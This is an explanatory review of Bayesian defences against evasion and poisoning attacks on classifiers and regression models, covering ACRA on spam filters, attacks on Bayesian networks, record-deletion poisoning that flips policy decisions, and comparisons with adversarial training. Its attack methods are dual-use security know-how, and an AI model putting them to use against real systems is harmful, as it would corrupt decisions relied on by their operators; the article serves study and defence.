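# David Ríos Insua on protecting classifiers from evasion and poisoning attacks

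## Attacks on classifiers and the first Bayesian defence (to 2019)

David Ríos Insua is a Spanish statistician at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid (ICMAT-CSIC) who studies how to make decisions against opponents. He and his co-authors have developed ways to protect classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, from people who disguise inputs to get past them. Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and Alberto Redondo worked on the early methods at the same institute, with Fabrizio Ruggeri of Italy's National Research Council in Milan. Pablo G. Arce joined for the later papers. Their approach is Bayesian. They use probability distributions to represent whatever the defender does not know, including what the attacker wants, and choose the answer that does best on average over them.

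### How a classifier decides, and how an attacker interferes

A classifier of this kind works in two stages. From training examples it estimates $p(y|x)$, the probability that an input with features $x$ belongs to class $y$. It then picks the class with the highest expected utility,

$$\arg\max_{y_C} \sum_{y} u(y_C, y)\, p(y|x),$$

where $u(y_C, y)$ is what the answer $y_C$ is worth to the operator when the truth is $y$. Suppose a filter gives an email a 70% chance of being spam. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the filter should block it. But suppose that missed spam costs 1 and a blocked legitimate email costs 10. Blocking then has an expected utility of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 and delivery one of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the filter should let the email through.

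All this assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in operation come from the same source as its training examples, an assumption that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) singles out. A spammer who has learned what gets mail blocked deliberately breaks this assumption by adding words that are common in legitimate messages. The filter then receives an observed input $x'$ instead of the original input $x$ that its probabilities describe. In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) let a simulated spammer change at most two of the 54 words that their filters looked for. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was the most accurate filter on clean mail but the least accurate on attacked mail, falling from 94.6% to 66.3%. Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that treats features as independent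 of one another within each class, fell from 89.1% to 77.4%.

This kind of attack, which changes an input after training so that the model misclassifies it, is called an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Biggio and Roli (2017) also sort attacks by goal in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field. In an integrity violation, the attacker aims to avoid detection without disrupting the system for everyone else. For a spam filter, this usually means that spammers alter their own spam and legitimate mail stays unchanged. The Madrid group's first defence addresses evasion attacks of this type and assumes that the training data is clean.

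### The game and the worst case

Biggio and Roli trace the field back to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game. The defender gains from right answers and loses from wrong ones. The attacker gains when a malicious item passes and pays for each feature changed. The textbook solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, but the number of strategies grows so fast with the number of features that computing one is generally hopeless. Dalvi and colleagues therefore concentrated on a short version with three steps:

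1. The defender trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, as if no attacker existed.
2. The attacker, who knows this filter completely, finds the cheapest changes that would get a blocked message through, and makes them if they cost less than the gain from success.
3. The defender, who knows the attacker's costs and gains, works out which originals the attacker would have turned into the message that arrived, and counts their probabilities towards the case for spam.

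The procedure depends on common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected each player to be able to make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek soon objected in *Adversarial Learning* that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a classifier, and studied how they might reverse-engineer one.

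Ríos Insua's group mainly objects that people in security conceal what they want and what they know, so a defence that needs the attacker's payoffs as an input won't have them. Game theorists address this with games of incomplete information, where each player has a private "type". But Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, argue that the standard solution still relies on common knowledge, because it assumes that both players share one prior distribution over the types and know that they share it.

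There is a way to avoid the attacker's payoffs altogether. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\, W_{\theta}(x,y) \,\big], \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of the data, $L$ the loss (a measure of error) and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes, for instance those that alter each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each example that raises the loss most, and $W_{\theta}(x,y)$ is the loss after that change. The outer minimisation fits the model to the altered examples. For the inner problem they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which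 takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings the change back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it falls outside.

A defender who trains this way doesn't need to predict what the attacker wants, because if the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attacker limited to $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed. Biggio and Roli similarly argue for testing against attackers with perfect knowledge, because such tests put an upper bound on the damage. I think this is a good reply, and it considerably narrows the common-knowledge objection.

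The objection applies fully to Dalvi and colleagues, whose model requires the defender to know the attacker's actual costs. It applies less to adversarial training, which assumes an all-knowing attacker as a precaution and doesn't require the defender to believe that one exists.

But the guarantee holds only if the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the attacks that people really mount. A printed sticker can fool an image classifier, in an example Ríos Insua and colleagues cite, but it is not a small change to every pixel. The training must also succeed. Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. A defender who prepares for the most harmful attack may also protect against things no attacker has reason to do. A forecast avoids this unnecessary protection, but it carries no guarantee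 if it is wrong. Banks and colleagues list eight such complaints about game theory but concede that none is decisive.

### Forecasting the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which Ríos Insua set out with Jesús Ríos and David Banks in 2009, is the group's method for making the forecast. The analyst advises one side only and treats the opponent's choice as a random quantity. For a classifier, the work begins with the attacker's decision. An attacker who holds a malicious item $x$ and considers an attack $a$ has the expected utility

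$$p\, u_A(\text{caught}, a) + (1-p)\, u_A(\text{missed}, a),$$

where $p$ is the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the defender will flag the altered item.

The defender knows neither the utilities nor $p$, and so puts a probability distribution on each. A computer then draws one value from every distribution, which gives one fully specified attacker, and finds that attacker's best attack. It repeats this $K$ times. The share of draws in which a given attack comes out best is the forecast probability of that attack:

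$$\hat{p}(a \mid x, +) = \frac{\text{number of draws in which } a \text{ is best}}{K}.$$

If adding the word "meeting" is the best move for 620 of 1,000 simulated spammers, the defender expects it with probability 0.62.

The difficult quantity to model is $p$, because it depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without a natural end. Banks and colleagues advise continuing this reasoning only as far as there is information to use. They also acknowledge that ARA, like game theory, takes significant effort. In the classifier work, the group mostly stops the reasoning early with a rule of thumb. It centres the distribution of $p$ on the defender's own probability that the altered item is malicious and adds some spread.

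### ACRA and the spam experiment

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, turned this into a working defence, which they call ACRA. It is an operation-time defence: the model trains as usual, and the extra reasoning happens when an input arrives. With $+$ for malicious and $-$ for innocent, ACRA picks the answer $y_C$ that maximises

$$u(y_C,+)\,p(+)\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'} \hat{p}(a_{x\to x'}|x,+)\,p(x|+) \;+\; u(y_C,-)\,p(-)\,p(x'|-).$$

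The sum runs over $\mathcal{X}'$, the set of originals that some attack could have turned into the observed input $x'$. Each original is weighted by how common it is among malicious items, $p(x|+)$, times the forecast probability that an attacker would change it into $x'$. The innocent term has no sum because innocent items arrive unaltered. Ríos Insua and colleagues show that with common knowledge, where every forecast would be 0 or 1, the rule would become the third step of Dalvi and colleagues' procedure.

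The main experiment used Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only whether each of 54 words appeared in an email. Naveiro and colleagues trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Their simulated spammer could add at most one word to each spam message. He gained 5 if the message got through and lost 5 if it did not, and adding a word reduced his payoff by 0.5. He also knew the true value of $p$. The defender's distributions for the spammer's gain and loss were centred on his actual gain and loss, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and each forecast used 1,000 draws.

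The table gives results when a correct classification is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The two-word rows come from another experiment on three sets of emails, in which ACRA examined a random sample half the size of the set of possible original emails.

| Emails and attack | Method | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no attack | Naive Bayes | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
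| Spambase, one word | Naive Bayes | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Spambase, one word | ACRA | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Spambase, two words | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase, two words | ACRA | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | ACRA | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
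| Ling-Spam, two words | ACRA | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

(The papers print 0.680 for the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocks in the first two rows. That cannot be squared with the accuracies beside it, while 0.068 fits both.)

Surprisingly, ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that allowing for an adversary works like regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also explain that adding a word takes so little effort that the simulated spammer almost always does it. A message that looks like unaltered spam is therefore probably legitimate, and ACRA lets it through. That gain depends on real spammers altering their messages as consistently as the simulated one does.

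The test was also easy, since the defender's model of the attacker was nearly correct. Naveiro and colleagues checked what happens when it is not, by shifting the attacker's $p$ away from the value the defender assumed. ACRA and the common-knowledge solution performed about equally when the shifts were small, though ACRA did worse if the defender had assumed too much uncertainty. ACRA was more accurate when the shifts were large, and its accuracy stayed above 87% even when they followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. This is fair evidence for the group's argument against common knowledge, but the check varied only $p$ and kept the attacker's gains and costs as the defender assumed them. It also does not address the worst-case reply, because the group compared its method with adversarial training only later.

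ACRA can be slow because it runs a simulation for every possible original of every input. If the spammer can add only one word, an email has at most 55 possible originals, but if the spammer can change any of the 54 words, it has $2^{54}$, about 18 quadrillion. Sampling the originals saves time, but too small a sample lowers accuracy. On the one-word attack, sampling half the originals gave 90.5% accuracy and was twice as fast at the median, while sampling a tenth gave only 84.1%.

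ACRA also handles only two classes, and it needs $p(x|y)$, a model of how features are distributed within each class. Naive Bayes provides this model, but most neural network classifiers don't, because they estimate $p(y|x)$ directly. Ríos Insua and colleagues call this requirement a main limitation, because naive Bayes ignores correlations between features and can be a weak classifier to build on.

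## Attacks on Bayesian models, and what has been done about poisoning (2025)

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the defence to larger problems by training classifiers on simulated attacks. Their method needs an explicit model of the attacker. Other researchers hoped that a Bayesian model would resist attacks without a model of the attacker.

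### The hope that averaging is enough

An ordinary neural network settles on one set of parameters $\theta$. A Bayesian neural network keeps a whole distribution over them, $p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$, the posterior given the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and averages over it to make a prediction:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. There were two reasons to expect it to resist evasion attacks. An alteration that fools one set of parameters might not fool the others. Parameter settings also tend to disagree about inputs unlike the training data, so the prediction for a doctored input should be visibly uncertain, and an operator could refuse to act on it.

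Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that such uncertainty could help to detect altered images. Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues argued in 2020 that, with unlimited data, the gradients an attacker follows vanish when averaged over the posterior. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found a Bayesian network much more robust than an ordinary one, without adversarial training. But they generated the attacks against an ordinary network, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who targets the Bayesian one. In their 2020 review, Ríos Insua and colleagues cited a result that certain idealised Bayesian networks have no adversarial examples, and called approximate versions with robustness guarantees a promising line of research.

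Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found mistakes in the code published by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues. The code applied the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, twice. It also averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of their averaged prediction. Numerical overflow set many of the gradients to zero, so the attack often had no direction to follow. The original papers had reported that a network fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact sampling method in use, had 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under a 40-step PGD attack. With the errors fixed, accuracy was 2.2%.

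Feng and colleagues also trained new Bayesian neural networks with four inference methods. None kept more than 7% accuracy under PGD attack on any of three image sets, and ordinary networks did about as badly. Feng and colleagues dispute only the claim that the theory protects real networks, not the theory itself for unlimited data.

Uncertainty did little better at detecting attacks. In this test, half the images were clean and half attacked, and the model discarded the images it was least sure of. Feng and colleagues averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over many discard rates. Random discarding would score 50%. Their strongest attack first fooled the classifier and then lowered its uncertainty. On handwritten digits, three of the four methods scored between 17% and 28%, because they mostly discarded the clean images. Feng and colleagues describe all four as failing, which slightly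 overstates the result, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still scored 60% on the digits. However, it scored only 41% on pictures of clothing and is too slow for large networks.

### Two goals for the attacker

Feng and colleagues mostly used standard attacks. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) designed attacks specifically for Bayesian models, including regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. They considered two goals for these attacks.

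An attacker may want to shift a single predicted quantity, such as a mean or an expected profit, to a target $G^*$. If $g$ defines the quantity, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \big\| \mathbb{E}_{y|x',\mathcal{D}}[g(x',y)] - G^* \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker may instead want to reshape the whole posterior predictive distribution, for instance to raise a prediction and also make it look more certain. The attacker then picks a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and, under the same limit, minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y|x',\mathcal{D}))$, which measures how far the predictive distribution is from the target.

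Both attacks need only random draws from the posterior, not a formula for it. In the single-quantity attack, the gradient is twice the gap between prediction and target, times the gradient of the prediction. Both factors are averages, so the attacker estimates each from a separate batch of draws and multiplies the results. Using one batch for both would bias the product, because their errors would be correlated. The attacker then follows this gradient as in PGD, keeping the change within $\varepsilon$.

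The gradient for the whole-distribution attack contains a ratio of averages, and dividing one estimated average by another gives a biased result even when each is estimated from a separate batch of draws. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. They vary the number of draws at random, usually taking few and occasionally many, and weight the differences between estimates from different sample sizes so that the errors cancel on average.

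### What the attacks achieved

The main regression tests used Bayesian linear models on three public datasets. The attacker tried to move each prediction to twice the average response in the training data. The table gives root mean squared distances, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the combined change to all features.

| Dataset | From attacker's target, no attack | From target, ε = 0.2 | From target, ε = 0.5 | From true value, no attack | From true value, ε = 0.5 |
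|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 4.75 |
| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 2.90 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.37 |

Attacks could steer the house-price model almost completely, but the heating model much less. In a linear model, an attack can move the mean prediction by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the coefficient vector. A model with large coefficients is therefore easy to steer, even if it averages over its parameters.

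Uncertainty can be harder to manipulate. Part of it is noise in the outcome, which changing the input does not affect in these linear models. The rest is uncertainty about the parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulates. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and two unrelated features, an attack meant to quadruple the variance of a prediction had no effect on it. When the two features had a correlation of 0.98, an attack of the same strength increased the variance.

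Images were more vulnerable. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits, then tested it on letters as well, which were not in its training data. Normally its predictions for letters had higher entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over more classes, so letters could be flagged as unfamiliar. The attacks raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the difference almost disappeared, and accuracy on the network's most confident predictions dropped sharply. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters. An attacker can therefore make a system reject good inputs without causing any wrong labels. However, the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the experiment provides little evidence about how difficult the attack would be on a large model.

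These attackers knew the model completely. To test attackers who knew less, Arce and colleagues imagined a winery that misreports 11 measurements of a wine to raise its estimated value from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker with full knowledge could reach the target at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and one who assumed the wrong network architecture did almost as well. An attacker with only the seven most predictive measurements ended 0.43 from the target, and one with a third of the training data ended 0.73 from it. With only the seven least predictive measurements, the gap was 1.36. Arce and colleagues call even this attack reasonably effective, but the gap is only about 1.6 when the winery reports honestly.

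Attacks on the wine model's whole distribution also worked under most of these handicaps. But in the two-feature simulation, an attacker with different training data and a different prior never inflated the uncertainty, at any attack strength. Secrecy seems to help in some settings, but it is a poor defense to rely on when a wrong guess about the architecture weakens the attack so little.

The distance limit is also a rough guide to which changes would go unnoticed. In one of the wine attacks, a scaled measurement of 0.006 falls by 0.133 to a negative value, which may not correspond to any real wine.

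### Poisoned data and the assumption that it is clean

All these attacks happen after training. Poisoning, which corrupts the training data itself, has had a place in the group's theory since 2020 but not in its working defences. Ríos Insua and colleagues wrote down what a defender should do with a possibly poisoned training set $\mathcal{T}'$. For each answer $y_C$, the defender should average its expected utility $\psi$ over the attacks $a_T$ that could have produced that set, undoing each in turn:

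$$\int \psi\big(y_C \mid x,\, a_T^{-1}(\mathcal{T}')\big)\, p(a_T|\mathcal{T}')\, da_T.$$

This applies ACRA's reasoning to a dataset instead of an email. But their worked example covers only evasion, with training data "clean by assumption", the same words Naveiro and colleagues had used for ACRA. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, also start from "a clean training dataset". One of their defences trains a model on simulated attacks, which prepares it for altered inputs after training but doesn't protect the training data. If someone has already tampered with the training examples, the model will learn from the tampered ones.

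Naveiro has studied poisoning from the attacker's side, in work of which Ríos Insua is not an author. In the attack of Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, every record that remains is genuine. The attacker only deletes some records and duplicates others. Each record $X_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is 0 if deleted, 1 if kept and 2 if duplicated, and the victim's posterior becomes

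$$\pi_w(\theta|\mathbf{X}) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_i \pi(X_i|\theta)^{w_i}.$$

The attacker chooses a target posterior and looks for record weights that bring the victim's posterior close to it with at most $B$ changes. The attacker uses draws from the two distributions to decide which records to alter. A record that fits the current posterior better than the target is a candidate for deletion, and one that fits the target better is a candidate for duplication.

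Carreau and colleagues tried this on data from a trial that randomly assigned 16,560 Mexican businesses to receive microcredit or not. A simple Bayesian model estimated the effect on profit at −4.71, with a 95% credible interval that just included zero. The attacker knew the data and the model, and could make 20 changes, equal to 0.12% of the records. After the attack, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, which would give a policymaker a reason to expand microcredit that the original result did not. The new interval barely excludes zero, and the attack also noticeably changed the estimated spread of profits, which might alert a careful analyst. Still, averaging over parameters did not protect the model against the loss or duplication of a few influential records.

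Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, simplified the attacker's task by letting the attacker target a decision directly instead of specifying a whole target posterior. In their example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether a new home needs treatment, which costs 2,000. The expected health cost of leaving the home untreated is 2,188, so the regulator orders treatment. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, lowers that estimate to 1,976 and reverses the decision. Homes in other counties affect the estimate because the model shares information between counties. Naveiro and colleagues chose a close decision on purpose, so seven is not a typical number.

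### What a defence would have to work out

Ríos Insua and his close co-authors do not appear to have worked out a defence against poisoning. The clearest evidence comes from Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, who wrote in November 2026 that the group's Bayesian defences address evasion. They called extending those defences to poisoning "a natural next step", using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

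That step is large. The 2020 formula assumes that the defender could reverse an attack if its form were known, but nobody can restore a deleted record from the records that remain. An ARA defence would need a probability distribution over the clean datasets $\mathcal{T}$ that might lie behind the received one:

$$p(\mathcal{T}|\mathcal{T}') \propto p(\mathcal{T})\,p(\mathcal{T}'|\mathcal{T}).$$

The first factor describes what clean data would look like, including records the defender has never seen. The second is a forecast of how an attacker would alter each possible clean dataset. The defender would then average predictions over all the possible clean datasets.

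There are far more possible datasets than possible inputs. If a poisoner could have added one word to each of 100 training emails, and each email has up to 55 possible originals, the training set has up to $55^{100}$ possible clean versions, or about $10^{174}$. Sampling could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The defender also can't safely treat the records one by one, because a good poisoner chooses them together. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas found that attacks which ranked the records only once soon stopped improving, since each deletion changes which other records matter.

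Each candidate dataset would also need its own posterior. Forecasting the attack would mean solving the poisoner's problem for many simulated poisoners, and each solution requires repeated sampling from a changing posterior. Carreau and colleagues found that this sampling was already the most computationally demanding part of constructing a single attack.

Other Bayesian defences avoid this calculation. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) proposes BayesClean, which uses a model's uncertainty to find and reject malicious training points. It improved on earlier defences when the poisoned points were designed to look normal. But this kind of filter can't stop an attacker who only deletes training points, because there are no malicious points to reject.

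Defenders can already audit their own data by running the poisoning attacks on it to see how few deletions would reverse a decision. The radon regulator would learn that deleting as few as seven homes would reverse the order, and could collect more measurements before acting. The audit would not show whether someone had already deleted other homes from the data.

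## A general Bayesian defence compared with adversarial training (2025–2026)

The Madrid group's earlier defences worked only for classification. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (revised June 2026), Arce and colleagues set out a version for any Bayesian model that predicts a class or a number. They also show that adversarial training is a special case of this defence and compare the two in experiments.

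### The adversarial channel

The framework is based on an adversarial channel, $p(x'|x,\theta)$, which is a probability distribution over the altered inputs $x'$ that an attacker might produce from an original input $x$. It depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ because an attacker who knows the model will pick changes that worsen that particular model's predictions.

In ACRA, the defender forecast attacks from the attacker's likely gains and costs. Channels could be built the same way, but Arce and colleagues build most of theirs from standard attacks. They add Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to an attack that follows the model's gradient. They also try a channel in which a separate neural network learns to produce damaging changes. These channels represent uncertainty about how an attacker will raise the model's error, but not about what the attacker wants. In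 this respect the new work is closer to adversarial training than to ACRA.

### Working back to the original input

The operation-time defence, which the paper calls "reactive", applies ACRA's reasoning to the channel. It averages the model's predictions for the possible original inputs, weighting each prediction by how likely the channel is to turn that input into $x'$.

A generative model could supply the possible originals, but Arce and colleagues simply use the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$. With $S$ parameter samples $\theta_s$ drawn from the posterior, the prediction is

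$$p(y|x',\mathcal{D}) \approx \sum_{s=1}^{S} v_s \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{si}\, p(y|x_i,\theta_s), \qquad w_{si} = \frac{p(x'|x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{k} p(x'|x_k,\theta_s)}.$$

If the channel is three times as likely to produce the observed image from a stored 4 as from a stored 9, the 4 gets three times the weight.

The defence has an offline and an online version, which differ only in the weight $v_s$ given to each parameter sample. The offline version sets every weight to $1/S$. The online version makes $v_s$ proportional to $\sum_i p(x'|x_i,\theta_s)$, which measures how well the sample explains the observed input. The input can help distinguish between parameters because an attacker would make different changes under different parameters. If one of two samples explains the input four times as well as the other, the online weights are 80% and 20%, while the offline weights are 50% each.

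Both versions require the defender to calculate the channel's probabilities, and for attacks with many steps there is usually no formula for them.

### Training on simulated attacks

The training-time defence, "proactive" in the paper, treats each training label $y_i$ as if it came from an attacked version of $x_i$ that nobody observed. The likelihood of each example then becomes an average over the channel:

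$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \int p(y_i|x',\theta)\, p(x'|x_i,\theta)\, dx'.$$

This needs no model of the inputs and no extra work in operation, where the trained model predicts directly from $x'$. Arce and colleagues prove that the two defences generally give different predictions. In their example, the operation-time prediction also includes uncertainty about the original input, and the two predictions can agree only if the defender could reverse the channel perfectly.

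The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they use variational inference to fit a simpler distribution to it. They also replace the logarithm of the average likelihood with the average of the logarithms, which is easier to estimate and never larger.

The replacement can change what the model learns. Suppose the channel attacks an image half the time, and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.98 on the clean version. If the probability on the attacked version falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the average likelihood falls only from 0.54 to 0.49, so the penalty for failing on attacks is small. But the average logarithm falls from −1.16 to −3.46, which is a heavy penalty.

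This may help explain a test on handwritten digits, in which Arce and colleagues compared the replacement with an objective closer to the exact one. With 50 simulated attacks per image, accuracy under attack was 0.83 for the replacement and 0.74 for the closer objective. With one attack per image, it was 0.67 for the replacement and 0.71 for the closer objective, but those results varied widely.

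### Adversarial training as a special case

Three assumptions turn the training-time defence into adversarial training:

1. The channel puts all its probability on the worst allowed change to each input, the one that makes the right label least likely. The integral then reduces to the likelihood at that single point.
2. The prior $p(\theta)$ is flat, so the posterior is proportional to the product of these worst-case likelihoods.
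3. The defender keeps only the most probable $\theta$ instead of the whole posterior.

Maximising a product of likelihoods is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so the result is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|x'-x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \big[-\log p(y_i|x',\theta)\big],$$

which is Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem with the negative log-likelihood as the loss.

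The operation-time defence similarly reduces to randomized smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, when it uses one parameter estimate, a Gaussian noise channel and no preference among possible originals. It then averages the model's answers over noisy copies of $x'$. Randomized smoothing can certify that no attack within a certain distance will change an answer, but Arce and colleagues do not extend that guarantee to other channels.

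Ye and Zhu proposed a Bayesian form of adversarial training in 2018. It alternates between drawing a model given the attacked data and drawing attacked data given the model. Arce and colleagues prove that the two conditional distributions used for these draws cannot both come from one joint distribution, so the procedure has no valid posterior to converge to. They leave open whether the method works in practice.

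The derivation makes the assumptions behind adversarial training explicit, but it doesn't show that other assumptions work better. A defender who spreads the channel's probability over many attacks prepares less for the worst one, so experiments have to show whether that is worthwhile.

### Results on handwritten digits

The main training-time defence is called MIX. Its channel produces clean images with Gaussian noise 40% of the time and noisy one-step attacks 60% of the time. The attacks are split equally among three kinds: one raises the usual classification loss, one uses an objective from Carlini and Wagner, and one raises the entropy of the prediction. The main text also mentions multi-step attacks, but the formula in the appendix contains only one-step attacks, all with strength $\varepsilon = 1$.

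Two simpler defences help show which components matter. OS50 trains on half clean images and half one-step attacks with added noise. NN50 replaces those attacks with changes produced by the learned network. The adversarial training baseline uses the same mix as OS50 but adds no noise to the attacks.

Arce and colleagues tested these models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a 50-step PGD attack at $\varepsilon = 2$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn four of the 784 pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.07. The table also gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better).

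| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| OS50 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| NN50 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Operation-time, offline | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Operation-time, online | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

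MIX kept its accuracy on clean digits and classified 70% of attacked digits correctly. OS50 already achieved most of the gain over adversarial training, so the variety of attacks in MIX added little. Clean examples were essential in training. A model trained only on noisy one-step attacks scored 0.84 on clean digits, and one trained only on the learned attacks scored 0.59.

The methods' probabilities were less reliable than their accuracies suggest. Under PGD, every method in the table had an NLL above 2.30, the score of a model that gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance. MIX still usually picked the right digit, but it was so confident when wrong that an operator could not safely rely on its probabilities.

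The online operation-time defence was the most accurate under PGD, but it took 2,470 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary prediction. It took this long even with only five parameter samples and 100 randomly chosen training images as possible originals. MIX does not slow prediction, but it roughly doubles the time per training step, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds.

Arce and colleagues say the operation-time defences lose clean accuracy because they smooth their predictions too much. The offline version's NLL of 10.18 doesn't fit that explanation, because very smooth predictions would score close to 2.30. Since 87% of its answers were right, an NLL that high means it gave the true digit almost no probability when it was wrong.

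### The adversarial training baseline

The baseline's 0.14 is surprisingly poor. Half of its training images were clean, yet it scored nine points below the undefended network on clean digits. OS50, which differs from it mainly in the added noise, scored 0.67 under PGD. The noise may help because it represents uncertainty about the attacker, as the theory suggests, or because it stops one-step training from failing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

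Arce and colleagues chose one-step training for the baseline because their own defences also train on one-step attacks. They then trained another baseline on multi-step PGD, the usual method. This baseline scored 0.95 on clean digits but only 0.15 under PGD at $\varepsilon = 2$. They concluded that a stronger baseline does not change the result.

However, this model did much better against smaller changes, scoring 0.77 at $\varepsilon \approx 1$ and 0.41 at 1.5. One would expect such a steep fall from a model trained for changes of about size 1, but the paper does not give the baseline's training strength, leaving such settings to its code repository. MIX was trained at $\varepsilon = 1$, so coping with attacks twice as large would count in its favour. But a defender who expected changes of size 2 would train against them, and the reported results do not clearly include a comparison with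 a model trained that way.

### Photographs and the public benchmark

The gap was much smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Under PGD at $\varepsilon = 2$, MIX had an accuracy of 0.79 and an NLL of 0.62, while adversarial training had 0.73 for both. Adversarial training was slightly better on clean photographs, with an accuracy of 0.92 against 0.91 and an NLL of 0.30 against 0.35. These figures are averages of two runs.

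The undefended network also kept an accuracy of 0.44 under this attack, which is suspiciously high. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its undefended CIFAR-10 model falls from 94.78% to 0.00% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Feng and colleagues' undefended Bayesian networks also failed almost completely under PGD.

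A difference in scale probably does not explain this. Arce and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixels. If the values ran from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 2$ would allow changes four times as large as those in *RobustBench*. If they instead divided the values by the standard deviation, which is about a quarter on CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2$ would correspond to roughly 0.5. An undefended network should fail in both cases.

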